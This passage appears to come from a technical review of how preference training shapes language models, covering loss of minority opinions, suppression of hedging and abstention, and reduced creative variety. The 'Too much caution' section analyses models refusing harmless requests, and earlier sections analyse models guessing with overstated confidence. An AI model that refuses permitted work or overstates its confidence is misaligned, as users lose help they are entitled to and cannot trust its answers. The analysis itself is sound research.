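Some of the loss occurs before the regularizer has any effect. If a compromise answer, C, is added that nobody ranks first or last, the 60% who like A best rank the answers A, C, B, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A therefore beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and C beats B by the same margin. If raters compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B.

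| | A | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' first choices | 60% | 0 | 40% |
| Policy that matches the scores exactly | 42.7% | 32.5% | 24.8% |
| Reverse KL, β = 0.1, even reference | 93.4% | 6.2% | 0.4% |

B's drop from 40% to 25% comes from pooling. The pooled scores no longer show that B was the favorite of two in five raters, and a different regularizer can't restore that information. The further drop to 0.4% comes from the objective, which gives score differences too much weight relative to variety, and a better regularizer could prevent it.

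### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that KL regularization distorts opinion even when the scores represent raters perfectly. At β = 1, the optimal odds between two answers are the raters' odds multiplied by the reference model's odds. If raters favor A by 60 to 40 and the reference model favors A by 80 to 20, the optimal model gives B a probability of 14%. If the reference model instead favors B by 80 to 20, B gets 73%, though only 40% of raters prefer it.

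In the extreme case, called *preference collapse*, the policy virtually ignores a minority preference because the reference model almost never gives the answer that the minority prefers. This can also happen to a majority preference. If 60% of raters prefer an answer that the reference model gives 1% of the time, a policy trained with KL regularization at β = 1 gives it 1.5% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues also argue that other f-divergences have the same problem. Their formula for this case omits the constant λ from the cutoff derivation, but the conclusion holds with λ included.

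Their evidence of collapse comes from pairs of responses to the same prompts, which they generated with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suggest that differences in response length may explain this. If so, the result is weak evidence about opinions, because a viewpoint's probability is the total probability of all the texts that express it, long or short.

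### The preference-matching regularizer

Xiao and colleagues looked for a regularizer R(π) whose optimum gives each response a probability proportional to e^r, where r is its score. In the 60/40 example, this policy gives exactly 60% and 40%. At the optimum, r + R(π) + πR′(π) must be the same for every response. In the desired policy, r equals log π plus a constant. Combining the two conditions gives

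R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The constants C₁ and C₂ don't affect which policy is best. The average of −log π over the policy's responses is its Shannon entropy, so *preference matching* amounts to adding an entropy bonus with a weight of 1 and dropping the reference model.

Dropping the reference model causes problems with real text because the reward model doesn't reliably give nonsense low scores, and with OPT-1.3B's vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, nearly all possible sequences are nonsense. After preference-matching training, OPT-1.3B's perplexity was about 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF, and its output no longer read like natural language.

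The conditional version uses the entropy bonus only where the reference probability is at least a threshold α, and an ordinary KL penalty elsewhere. Xiao and colleagues prove that responses above the threshold still match the reward model's preferences. They tested thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, but a hundred-token response almost never has a probability that high, so the threshold probably applied to individual tokens. If so, the proof for whole responses doesn't directly cover the experiments.

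The paper's main measure is the KL divergence between the trained model's preference for one of two responses and the reward model's preference, where lower is better. The headline improvements of 29% and 41% are on this measure.

| Model | Method | Divergence from reward model's preferences | Average length | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | KL | 2.23 | 108 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | Conditional matching, α = 0.3 | 1.57 | 254 | 0.79 |
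| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | KL | 1.16 | 110 | 1.85 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | Conditional matching, α = 0.5 | 0.68 | 229 | 1.71 |

The match with the reward model improved, but entropy fell in both cases, even though the method is supposed to reward it. Responses also became more than twice as long. The Llama model trained with KL ended at a divergence of only 0.01 from the reference model, so its score of 2.23 mostly reflects the reference model. The experiments support the claim that conditional matching brings a model's relative probabilities closer to a reward model's, but they don't show that minority opinions became more common in the model's answers.

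### Separating variety from loyalty to the reference

The KL penalty does two jobs. It rewards entropy, and it penalizes responses that the reference model finds unlikely. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give each job its own coefficient. Their method, soft preference learning (SPL), maximizes

(average score) + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

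where H(π) is the policy's entropy and H(π, π_ref) is the average of −log π_ref over the policy's responses. Setting α = β gives the ordinary KL penalty. The optimal policy is proportional to

π_ref^(β/α) · e^(r/α)

In this formula, only α determines how strongly training amplifies a score gap. With an even reference and α = 1, the 60/40 vote stays 60/40 for any value of β. Preference matching is the special case α = 1 and β = 0.

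Slocum and colleagues report that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, ordinary KL regularization turns an 80/20 split into 99.9999% for the majority answer. With a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, the KL term is all that protects the minority answer, although Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to that term. The KL penalty provides too little entropy when β is small, and raising β also ties the policy more closely to the reference model's biases.

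The separate coefficients help most when the minority answer is rare in the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives B 1% and A 99%, and raters split 60/40 in favor of A. KL regularization at β = 1 leaves B with 0.7%, while SPL with α = 1 and β = 0.1 gives it 30%. But the same SPL setting weakens the reference model's protection against nonsense. At equal scores, nonsense that the reference model makes 10^20 times less likely than a sensible answer becomes only a hundred times less likely. This probably contributes to the quality drop Slocum and colleagues saw at high α. They got the best results with α between β and 1, short of proportional representation.

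One test of political variety used 32 open-ended responses to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass test. A language model rated each response on a four-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. On the median question, responses from SPL at α/β = 2 received more varied ratings than those from DPO. DPO at a temperature of 1.4 matched SPL's spread, but its text was much less coherent.

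The test didn't compare the spread of ratings with public opinion, so greater variety might not mean better representation. Setting α/β = 2 also gives results that are far from proportional when β is small. At β = 0.1, the value in the chat experiments, it would still turn an 80/20 split into about 1,000 to 1.

*Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) uses a loss that fits the policy's relative probabilities for two answers to the split in raters' votes. With its exponent set to 1, the loss for the 60/40 example is lowest when A has 60% of the pair's probability and B has 40%. The proof of this result assumes unlimited data. If only one rater compares A with B, the loss is lowest when the losing answer has zero probability, as in DPO. The full method adds a KL penalty over the model's whole output, which moves the optimum away from an exact match with the votes.

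### Measurements of opinion spread

Researchers had measured narrow opinion distributions before these methods appeared. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of US adults. They compared the probabilities each model gave the options with how people had answered. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, trained with human feedback, typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option.

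The match between text-davinci-003 and political moderates was 0.705, compared with 0.792 for davinci, OpenAI's earlier base model. The match with liberals also fell, from 0.774 to 0.721, even though text-davinci-003 tended to choose the answer most common among liberals and moderates. Members of every group disagree with each other, so a model that always picks one answer represents even its closest group badly.

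Human feedback didn't always have this effect. A feedback-trained model from AI21 Labs matched moderates about as well as the company's base models did. Every model, including the base models, represented some groups poorly, such as widowed people and those aged 65 or over, so preference training can't be the only cause.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) compared more pairs of models on an international opinion survey. The table shows the Jensen-Shannon distance between each model's answers and those of US respondents. A lower distance means the answers are more similar.

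| Model | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Gemma, 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The distance between US and Japanese respondents was 0.26. Even the base models were further than that from US respondents, and alignment usually increased the distance. Alpaca, a version of the original LLaMA fine-tuned on example answers without any preference comparisons, had a distance of 0.41, compared with 0.38 for LLaMA. Some of the narrowing can therefore happen before preference training.

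More recent models show the same concentration. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) gave models 2,262 situations that call for a choice between actions, and ten people judged each one. Even where people split about evenly, repeated samples from one model at a temperature of 1.0 mostly contained the same choice more than 90% of the time. Different models also tended to choose the same action.

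An even split should produce equal scores, and the KL formula would then keep the reference model's proportions. The models' agreement must therefore have another source, such as a lopsided reference model, training data from raters with different views, or small errors in the scores. Small errors would be enough, since at β = 0.1 a reward model that scores a 50/50 split as 55/45 turns an even reference into roughly 90/10.

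*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports that DPO made human-written responses less likely in every combination of model and dataset, whether or not the model had first been fine-tuned on human responses. In models that had been fine-tuned this way, DPO also moved generated responses away from human ones in all four settings, but in models that had not, it moved them closer in three of four.

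The paper distinguishes between what people write, which a survey roughly measures, and what they prefer to read, which preference training optimizes for. A model can therefore move away from the distribution of human responses because training is working as intended.

### Views that never reach the raters

A viewpoint can also disappear because raters never see it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For a set of everyday requests, participants chose between responses that reflected different values, such as a religious or a secular reply to someone who is grieving. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models.

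People's choices varied widely within every country. In English, nearly all the models' responses leaned towards secular values and self-expression. By the researchers' measure, these responses covered only 41% of individual preferences. This figure leaves out cases where people picked an ordinary Llama response that was also offered, so it may overstate the mismatch. The study also didn't compare models before and after preference training, so its results can't show what narrowed the responses.

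The narrow range affects later training, because raters usually choose among a few responses sampled from a model. On average across models, only 15% of sets of four sampled responses included at least one that expressed traditional values, so a rater who wanted such a response usually couldn't choose one. Zhang and colleagues found it hard to teach models these preferences from such data with prompting, supervised fine-tuning, DPO or GRPO, even when the candidate responses came from 21 different models.

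Asking one model to write four responses that "represent diverse values" raised the figure for traditional values from 15% to 60%. Models trained with each of the four methods then learned the preferences much better. The models could evidently still express these values, but rarely did so by default. Zhang and colleagues generated candidates this way for Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the five countries.

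### Several views in one answer

Except for the survey of preferences, these all measure variation across answers. If a model explains the case for both A and B in every answer, its answers hardly vary, but every user sees the minority view. Sorensen and colleagues call variation that matches a population *distributional pluralism*, and the presentation of all reasonable views *Overton pluralism*.

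Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) found in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that alignment can replace distributional pluralism, where different samples express different views, with Overton pluralism, where a single answer presents several views. They asked Llama 2 and its chat version 434 contested questions, with five samples per question. The chat version's answers to the same question shared more words than the base model's, and averaged 412 words rather than 37. GPT-4 classified each answer as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, while the chat version gave many more "both" answers and was more consistent from sample to sample.

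Lake and colleagues also looked for useful content that the chat version had dropped. When a base-model answer contained information that the chat version's answer lacked, GPT-4 usually rated the base-model answer as unhelpful. They conclude that most of the apparent loss of diversity comes from removing poor content and combining the rest into longer answers.

This is a good reason not to treat every drop in variation as a loss of viewpoints. But the evidence comes from one small model, and GPT-4 may undervalue the same unusual views that preference training suppresses. An answer can also be labeled "both" even if it dismisses one side in a sentence or omits a third position. Including several views in one answer doesn't help when the model must choose one option or take one action, as in the survey questions and the situational tests.

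Preference training can encourage breadth if enough raters prefer a broad answer to one that takes their own side. Suppose the compromise answer C in the earlier example explains both sides. With the original rankings, C gets only 6% at β = 0.1, because every rater prefers an answer that takes their own side. If a quarter of A's supporters preferred C to A, C would beat A by 55 to 45, and the same optimization would raise C to nearly 80%. Sorensen and colleagues warn that people's preference for assertive answers may work against breadth. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a small model to present several perspectives in one answer, rather than relying on raters to favor breadth.

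### When the minority is wrong

Some minority answers are mistakes. If 40% of raters believe a false statement, a policy that matches their votes will repeat it 40% of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore want matching only for prompts without a single correct answer, but their objective doesn't identify those prompts. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish correct answers, which are conclusively verifiable or almost universally accepted, from reasonable ones, which have inconclusive evidence or substantial support. Someone still has to decide which standard applies to each prompt, and a mistake can produce false balance.

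Slocum and colleagues' results on mathematics show that variety can reduce accuracy when there is a correct answer. On easy grade-school problems, DPO was right on 34% of first attempts and SPL at α/β = 1.2 on 22%. Variety helped only on hard problems with many attempts. With 128 attempts each, DPO solved 49% of the hard grade-school problems, and SPL at α/β = 1.1 solved 58%.

Even on matters of taste, a minority vote may reflect carelessness. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% rate of disagreement between raters in their chat dataset, and note that researchers attribute much of it to random error. If so, favoring the majority removes noise. Pooled votes can't distinguish firm disagreement from carelessness, but asking the same raters again would help, because those with firm views should vote the same way. The Community Alignment dataset allows a partial check, since at least ten people judged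 each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, and 44% of all its judgments include a written explanation.

### Whose split to match

Even when training fits the raters' votes perfectly, the result depends on who the raters are. Suppose 80% of one group and 30% of another prefer A. If the first group supplies 60% of the raters, the pooled vote is 60/40 in favor of A. If it supplies 40%, the vote is 50/50. Preferences within each group are the same in both cases, but with β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives A and B equal probability, this change in recruitment raises the trained model's probability of B from 1.7% to 50%.

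Santurkar and colleagues note that almost none of the raters in OpenAI's published InstructGPT study were 65 or older, and that this age group was among those the models represented worst. Sorensen and colleagues ask which population a general-purpose assistant should represent, and point out that proportional representation would also reproduce common harmful opinions. Santurkar and colleagues propose their survey measure for detecting failures of representation, and advise developers not to optimize for it indiscriminately.

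Proportional sampling also serves individual users poorly. If 60% of users want answer A and 40% want answer B, a model that always gives A satisfies 60% of them. A model that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time satisfies only 52% on average, because users in both groups sometimes get the answer the other group wants. A model conditioned on each user's preference could satisfy everyone.

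A new regularizer can't address the loss caused by pooling preferences, so some methods fit groups or individuals separately. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes personalized reward models and Group Preference Optimization, which adapts a model to a group using limited information about its preferences. But a separate score for each group still pools opinions within the group, and a small β can still remove minority views there. Santurkar and colleagues add that steering a model towards a user's group could increase polarization and create echo chambers.

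Other researchers train models on survey results directly. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) had models estimate how a group's opinions are distributed, then calibrated the estimates with survey data. Averaged over five models, the match rose from 82.7 to 86.0 for people aged 65 or over and from 85.1 to 88.4 for people under 30, so the gap between the age groups stayed at 2.4 points. Most of the gain came from one small model, while the best model scored about 92 before calibration and barely changed.

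*Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) also trains a model on how opinions differ between groups. Its method reduced the real survey data needed by up to 69% across five survey datasets. Both methods aim to predict opinion accurately. A model could use such a prediction to tell a user how many people hold each view, without randomly sampling its own answer in those proportions.

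## What happens to hedging and admissions of ignorance

Researchers can check expressions of doubt against an answer key, unlike opinions, at least over many answers. A model that hedges on 100 answers and gets 95 of them right is too cautious, and one that gives 100 answers without hedging and gets 40 of them wrong is not cautious enough.

### Hedged wording, stated confidence and abstention

A model can express doubt through *hedged wording*, such as "I think it's Port Vila". Hedging is right when the model has a useful guess that may well be wrong, because people take a plain statement as a sign of certainty. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 people trivia questions with the opening words of an AI agent's answer and asked whether they would rely on it. They relied on openings like "I'm certain it's" about 90% of the time, and on plain statements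 almost as often. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. A score can undervalue a hedge because raters find it weak, or because they already know the answer is right and learn nothing from the hedge.

*Stated confidence* is a number or phrase that gives the model's chance of being right. It is *calibrated* if, for example, answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A single answer can't show whether a model is calibrated, so a rater comparing two answers can't reward calibration, and a verifier that checks only the final answer doesn't score the stated confidence.

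*Abstention* means declining to answer. It is the right response when the expected harm of answering exceeds the expected benefit. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, answering is better than abstaining only above 75% confidence. Many scoring rules give zero for both abstentions and errors.

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it could attach accurate confidence figures to its answers and still never decline a question.

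### What raters and reward models prefer

Zhou and colleagues looked for a bias against expressions of uncertainty in four datasets used to train an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% compared with 2.72%, so raters did not favor confident wording. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. These counts don't control for content. People and models tend to hedge when they know less, so raters may have rejected hedged answers because they were poor, not because they were hedged.

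The reward model penalized hedging much more heavily. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged statements means the plain one would be preferred 99.7% of the time. Hedges may look most out of place in answers to short factual questions, so the gap could be smaller on other kinds of questions.

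Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models on pairs of responses that differed only in stated confidence. They took each response in a standard test set for reward models and appended a random confidence score, from 7 to 10 in one copy and from 0 to 3 in the other. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, whether the response itself was good or bad, so quality can't explain the preference. But reward-model training data rarely contains such scores, so the models may have been reacting to an unfamiliar format, for instance by treating "9" as a rating of the response.

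### How training amplifies the penalty

If raters dislike hedging even slightly, that is enough to make hedges rare. Suppose the reference model gives the same answer plainly 70% of the time and with a hedge the other 30%. If the raters' 9% difference means that plain text wins 54.5% of comparisons, the score gap is 0.18. The table shows how often the optimal policy hedges at β = 0.1, first with this gap and then with the OpenAssistant model's gap. The chi-squared penalty is again ½(u − 1)². Wang and colleagues write the penalty without the ½, and with that version the policy would still hedge 11% of the time in the first row.

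| Score gap | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 (raters) | 6.6% | 11.6% | 0 |
| 5.89 (reward model) | 10⁻²⁶ | 0.5% | 0 |

The choice of regularizer matters in the first row, but no regularizer in the table can fully offset the effect of the reward model's exaggeration of the raters' view. The earlier caveats about score scales and unfinished training apply here too.

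Zhou and colleagues found a change in the predicted direction. OpenAI's base model davinci and its supervised successor text-davinci-002 hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while text-davinci-003, trained with human feedback, expressed certainty more often than it hedged. Llama 2 models showed the same reversal, but their chat versions had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the GPT comparison better isolates the effect of human feedback if OpenAI changed little else between versions.

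In 2023, the same researchers put 284 exam questions to nine deployed models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families, using 49 different prompts. With a basic prompt, only 5% of answers said anything about certainty. Explicit requests raised this to 65%, so the models could still express doubt but rarely did so unasked. Across all prompts, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% hedged. The confident answers were right 53% of the time and the hedged ones 32%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Hedging therefore helped identify which answers to distrust, and users lose that information when a model stops hedging.

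Leng and colleagues compared the confidence that models stated before and after preference training. The models gave a range of confidence scores before training, but mostly gave scores near the top of the scale after training with DPO or PPO (proximal policy optimization, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF).

They write that PPO also made calibration worse, but their results are mixed. For Llama3-8B, calibration error fell in nine of twelve comparisons, and for Mistral-7B the changes were small and went both ways. On grade-school math with step-by-step reasoning, Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 55% to 74% while its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. Those figures fit a model whose stated confidence is nearly 100% before and after training. Its calibration error fell because more of its answers were right, and it became no better at recognizing the wrong ones. Researchers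 who report only calibration error can therefore miss a loss of expressed doubt.

### Why guessing beats abstaining

Right-or-wrong grading discourages abstention even when a verifier does the grading and ignores wording. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) compares language models with students taking an exam. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Even a random guess at somebody's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Abstaining is therefore never the best choice under such grading, however low the model's confidence.

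*Why Language Models Hallucinate* examines ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine give an abstention no more credit than a wrong answer. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its grading guide may still score an abstention below a flawed answer. The paper proposes that each question state a confidence threshold t, with 1 point for a correct answer, zero for abstaining, and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for an error. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its formula). A guess with a 30% chance of being right is then worth 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, while an answer with an 80% chance is worth 0.2.

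The same reasoning applies to training. Suppose a group of questions looks alike to a model, so it must treat them the same way, and the reference model abstains on half of them. The table shows the share of these questions on which the KL optimum abstains at β = 0.1.

| Grading | Guesses right 10% of the time | Guesses right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 27% | 0.2% |
| Abstaining earns 0.3 | 88% | 4.7% |
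| Errors cost 1 | 99.97% | 12% |

Under right-or-wrong grading, a smaller β makes the policy abstain less often. At β = 0.01, the optimal policy abstains on about 0.005% of the questions where nine guesses in ten are wrong. If abstaining earns credit or errors are penalized, a smaller β makes the policy abstain more reliably on those questions.

Exact filtering with a right-or-wrong verifier removes all abstentions. If a model says "I don't know" 70% of the time, answers correctly 3% of the time and answers wrongly 27% of the time, the filtered policy always gives the correct answer. The verifier is right to reject "I don't know", which isn't the correct answer, whereas rejecting a valid proof is an error. The filtered policy is also better on that question. The harm occurs on new questions, if the model has learned to answer without having learned the relevant fact. GRPO gets no signal from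 groups in which every response fails, so the pressure against abstaining comes from questions that the model sometimes gets right.

Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and don't train models under different grading rules. They also argue that part of the problem starts before preference training. If 20% of birthdays in the training text appear only once, they predict that a calibrated base model will invent at least about 20% of birthdays. They add that RLHF and DPO have reduced some errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, so preference training can make a model more truthful but less likely to admit ignorance.

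### Rewards that restore calibrated answers

Leng and colleagues correct the bias in two ways. The first, PPO-M, fine-tunes the reward model on copies of the same response with different confidence scores. It teaches the reward model to favor high confidence on responses that raters chose and low confidence on those they rejected. The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes the score during training:

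adjusted score = r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the response without its confidence statement, r̄ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence, between 0 and 1. A response that claims 90% confidence gains 0.8 if it scores 1 point above average and loses 0.8 if it scores 1 point below.

On a test of common sense, Llama3-8B's calibration error was 0.17 after ordinary PPO and 0.05 after PPO-C, with almost the same accuracy. But the chance that a random correct answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one stayed at 58%, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. PPO-C had lowered the model's average confidence to a suitable level without making confidence a better guide to which answers were right.

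Calibrated DPO (CDPO), the DPO version of the method, adds the confidence comparisons to the usual pairs, and it improved this ability on some tasks. On grade-school mathematics, it reduced Mistral-7B's calibration error to 0.19, compared with 0.35 after ordinary DPO on the same responses, and raised the chance of ranking a correct answer above a wrong one from 60% to 72%. On science questions, its calibration error was higher than ordinary DPO's.

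These methods still depend on raters or a reward model to identify good responses. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use a verifier instead. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The squared term is the *Brier score*, which forecasters use to judge probabilities. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, claiming full confidence earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while claiming 30% earns 0.09. In general, the honest claim is the best one and earns p², where p is the chance of being right, so a more accurate answer always earns more.

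Replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic score would sometimes reward the model for answering wrongly on purpose. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn about −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. The model would do better to answer wrongly whenever its chance of being right was below about 65%. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded scoring rule, suitably weighted, avoids this problem.

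Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other datasets.

| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
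| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right or wrong, plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained on right-or-wrong rewards gets the same results as a model that outputs 100% confidence every time. Its calibration error equals its error rate, and its confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones no better than chance. Adding the Brier score to the reward raised that ranking measure from 0.50 to 0.69 and lowered accuracy by about one point. Neither training run used a KL penalty, so the difference comes from the reward. The comparison somewhat favors the new reward, because the other model was not trained to output its confidence and did so only at testing.

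The Brier reward doesn't teach a model to abstain. A refusal with zero confidence receives a reward of 0, while an honest guess with probability p of being correct receives p² on average, which is never less. The model should therefore answer every question and report low confidence in its poor guesses. A developer can then hide answers below a chosen confidence threshold, which can differ between users.

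Training can instead reward abstention directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) adds an adjustable reward for "I don't know" to training with a verifier. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The developer has to choose the size of the reward, which sets the threshold for abstaining. With a reward of 0.3, a model should abstain whenever it has less than a 30% chance of being right.

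### Guessing rates in current models

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. The benchmark also has a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalize refusals. When the benchmark was released, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, so they scored lower than a program that refused every question would have.

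Rates now vary widely. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut its rate from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy. In October, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so the OpenAI figures aren't directly comparable with the current rates.

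A model can also have a low guessing rate because it knows little and refuses often. On an earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for the very small model MiniCPM5-1B. The net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is a fairer measure. Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, at 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it gets about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, which with a guessing rate of 11% implies about 59% right and 5% wrong. Carbon is better if the penalty for an error equals the credit for a correct answer, but Fable 5.1 is better if errors carry no penalty.

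We can't infer from these differences which regularizer a company used. The products differ in what they learned in pretraining, their preference data and any credit for abstaining, and the same product can behave differently at different levels of reasoning effort. OpenAI's drop from 92% to 51% shows that a developer can greatly reduce guessing between releases, but the drop could have come from a new reward, new data or a new penalty.

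### Too much caution

Preference training can also produce needless caveats and refusals. If 60% of raters favor refusing a borderline request, the earlier arithmetic for opinions gives a KL optimum at β = 0.1 that refuses 98% of the time. Telling raters to put safety first would make such majorities more common. The same model could then refuse harmless requests and still guess at birthdays, because the two habits come from comparisons on different prompts.

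Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Leng and colleagues measured refusals, so their evidence of overconfidence doesn't count against the possibility that preference training increases refusals. But the training doesn't always increase them, because likelihood displacement can remove refusals even when the labels favor them.

Experiments with prompts give some idea of how many answers are lost to caution. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain when evidence was missing made GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini decline 10% of the questions they could have answered. The test had only 50 questions in all, so this was at most five refusals per model, and it involved no training. The paper's larger test can't detect excessive caution, because abstaining is correct on all 100 of its questions and a model that refused everything would get full marks.

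Overconfidence may do more lasting harm than excessive doubt. In a longer version of their trivia game, Zhou and colleagues gave players feedback over 50 rounds. Among the first 20 rounds, one group saw five confident wrong answers and another saw five hedged correct answers. In those rounds, the overconfidence group made the right decision 76% of the time and the hedging group 66%. In the remaining rounds, when the agent's wording matched its accuracy, the hedging group rose to 98% but the overconfidence group reached only 86%. This evidence is suggestive at best, since each group had 25 people and the game used a single kind of question, but it is a reason not to treat a needless hedge and a confident error as equally bad.

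### Does the regularizer affect hedging?

A limited search found no study that varies the regularizer or the DPO variant and measures hedged wording or abstention. CDPO comes closest among the DPO variants, but it adds new comparisons and keeps the same regularizer, so it tests only the effect of the comparisons.

Wang and colleagues connect the regularizer with calibration by proving that the divergence between two policies limits how much their calibration errors can differ. A trained model that stays close to a well-calibrated reference model therefore can't become badly calibrated. Their result concerns the probabilities a model gives to its answers, not the words users see, so a model could keep those probabilities accurate and still stop saying "I think". The bound also can't show which penalty best preserves calibration when training pushes equally hard for a high score under each.

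The models for a direct test may already exist. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 variants of DPO, five times each, and compared their accuracy on grade-school mathematics. After correction for multiple comparisons, only SimPO differed significantly from ordinary DPO, and it was 11.5 points worse. Researchers could ask the same models questions with known answers, including some that the starting model can't answer, and count hedges, confident errors and refusals. They would also need to repeat the training with a reward model that has no bias against doubt, to separate the effect of the penalty from that of the scores.

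## What happens to variety in creative and open-ended writing

Jokes, stories and poems have no answer key, so nobody can show that a story a model no longer writes was correct. Researchers measure how much a model's responses differ from one another, and judge their quality separately. How much variety seems to be lost depends a good deal on the measure.

### How researchers measure variety

The simplest measures count phrases. *Distinct-2* is the number of different two-word sequences in a set of responses, divided by the total number of two-word sequences. *Self-BLEU* measures how much each response's phrasing overlaps with the others, so a lower value means more variety.

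Other measures use *embeddings*, vectors that a separate model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar vectors. Diversity is then one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of responses. Researchers can also count the answers that differ in substance, using a classifier or a language model to group equivalent answers. Or they can ask people how varied or original the responses are.

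These measures can disagree completely, as with two made-up sets of metaphors about time:

| Responses | Distinct-2 | Different ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Time is a river. Time is a thief. Time is a tailor. | 56% | 3 |
| Time is a river. Hours flow like water downstream. Our days drift along one current. | 100% | 1 |

Something similar happens with real models. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics. When they told the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions the embeddings spread over, rose from 13.8 to 44.8. They also had a language model sort the responses by core idea. The effective number of ideas, meaning the number of equally common ideas that would give the same entropy, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that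 chance could explain. However, the most common idea's share of the responses that the language model could classify fell from 48% to about 35%.

A variety score means little without a quality score, because a model that printed random words would score very high on distinct-2. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore propose measuring diversity only among responses that reach a quality threshold.

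### Early measurements of RLHF

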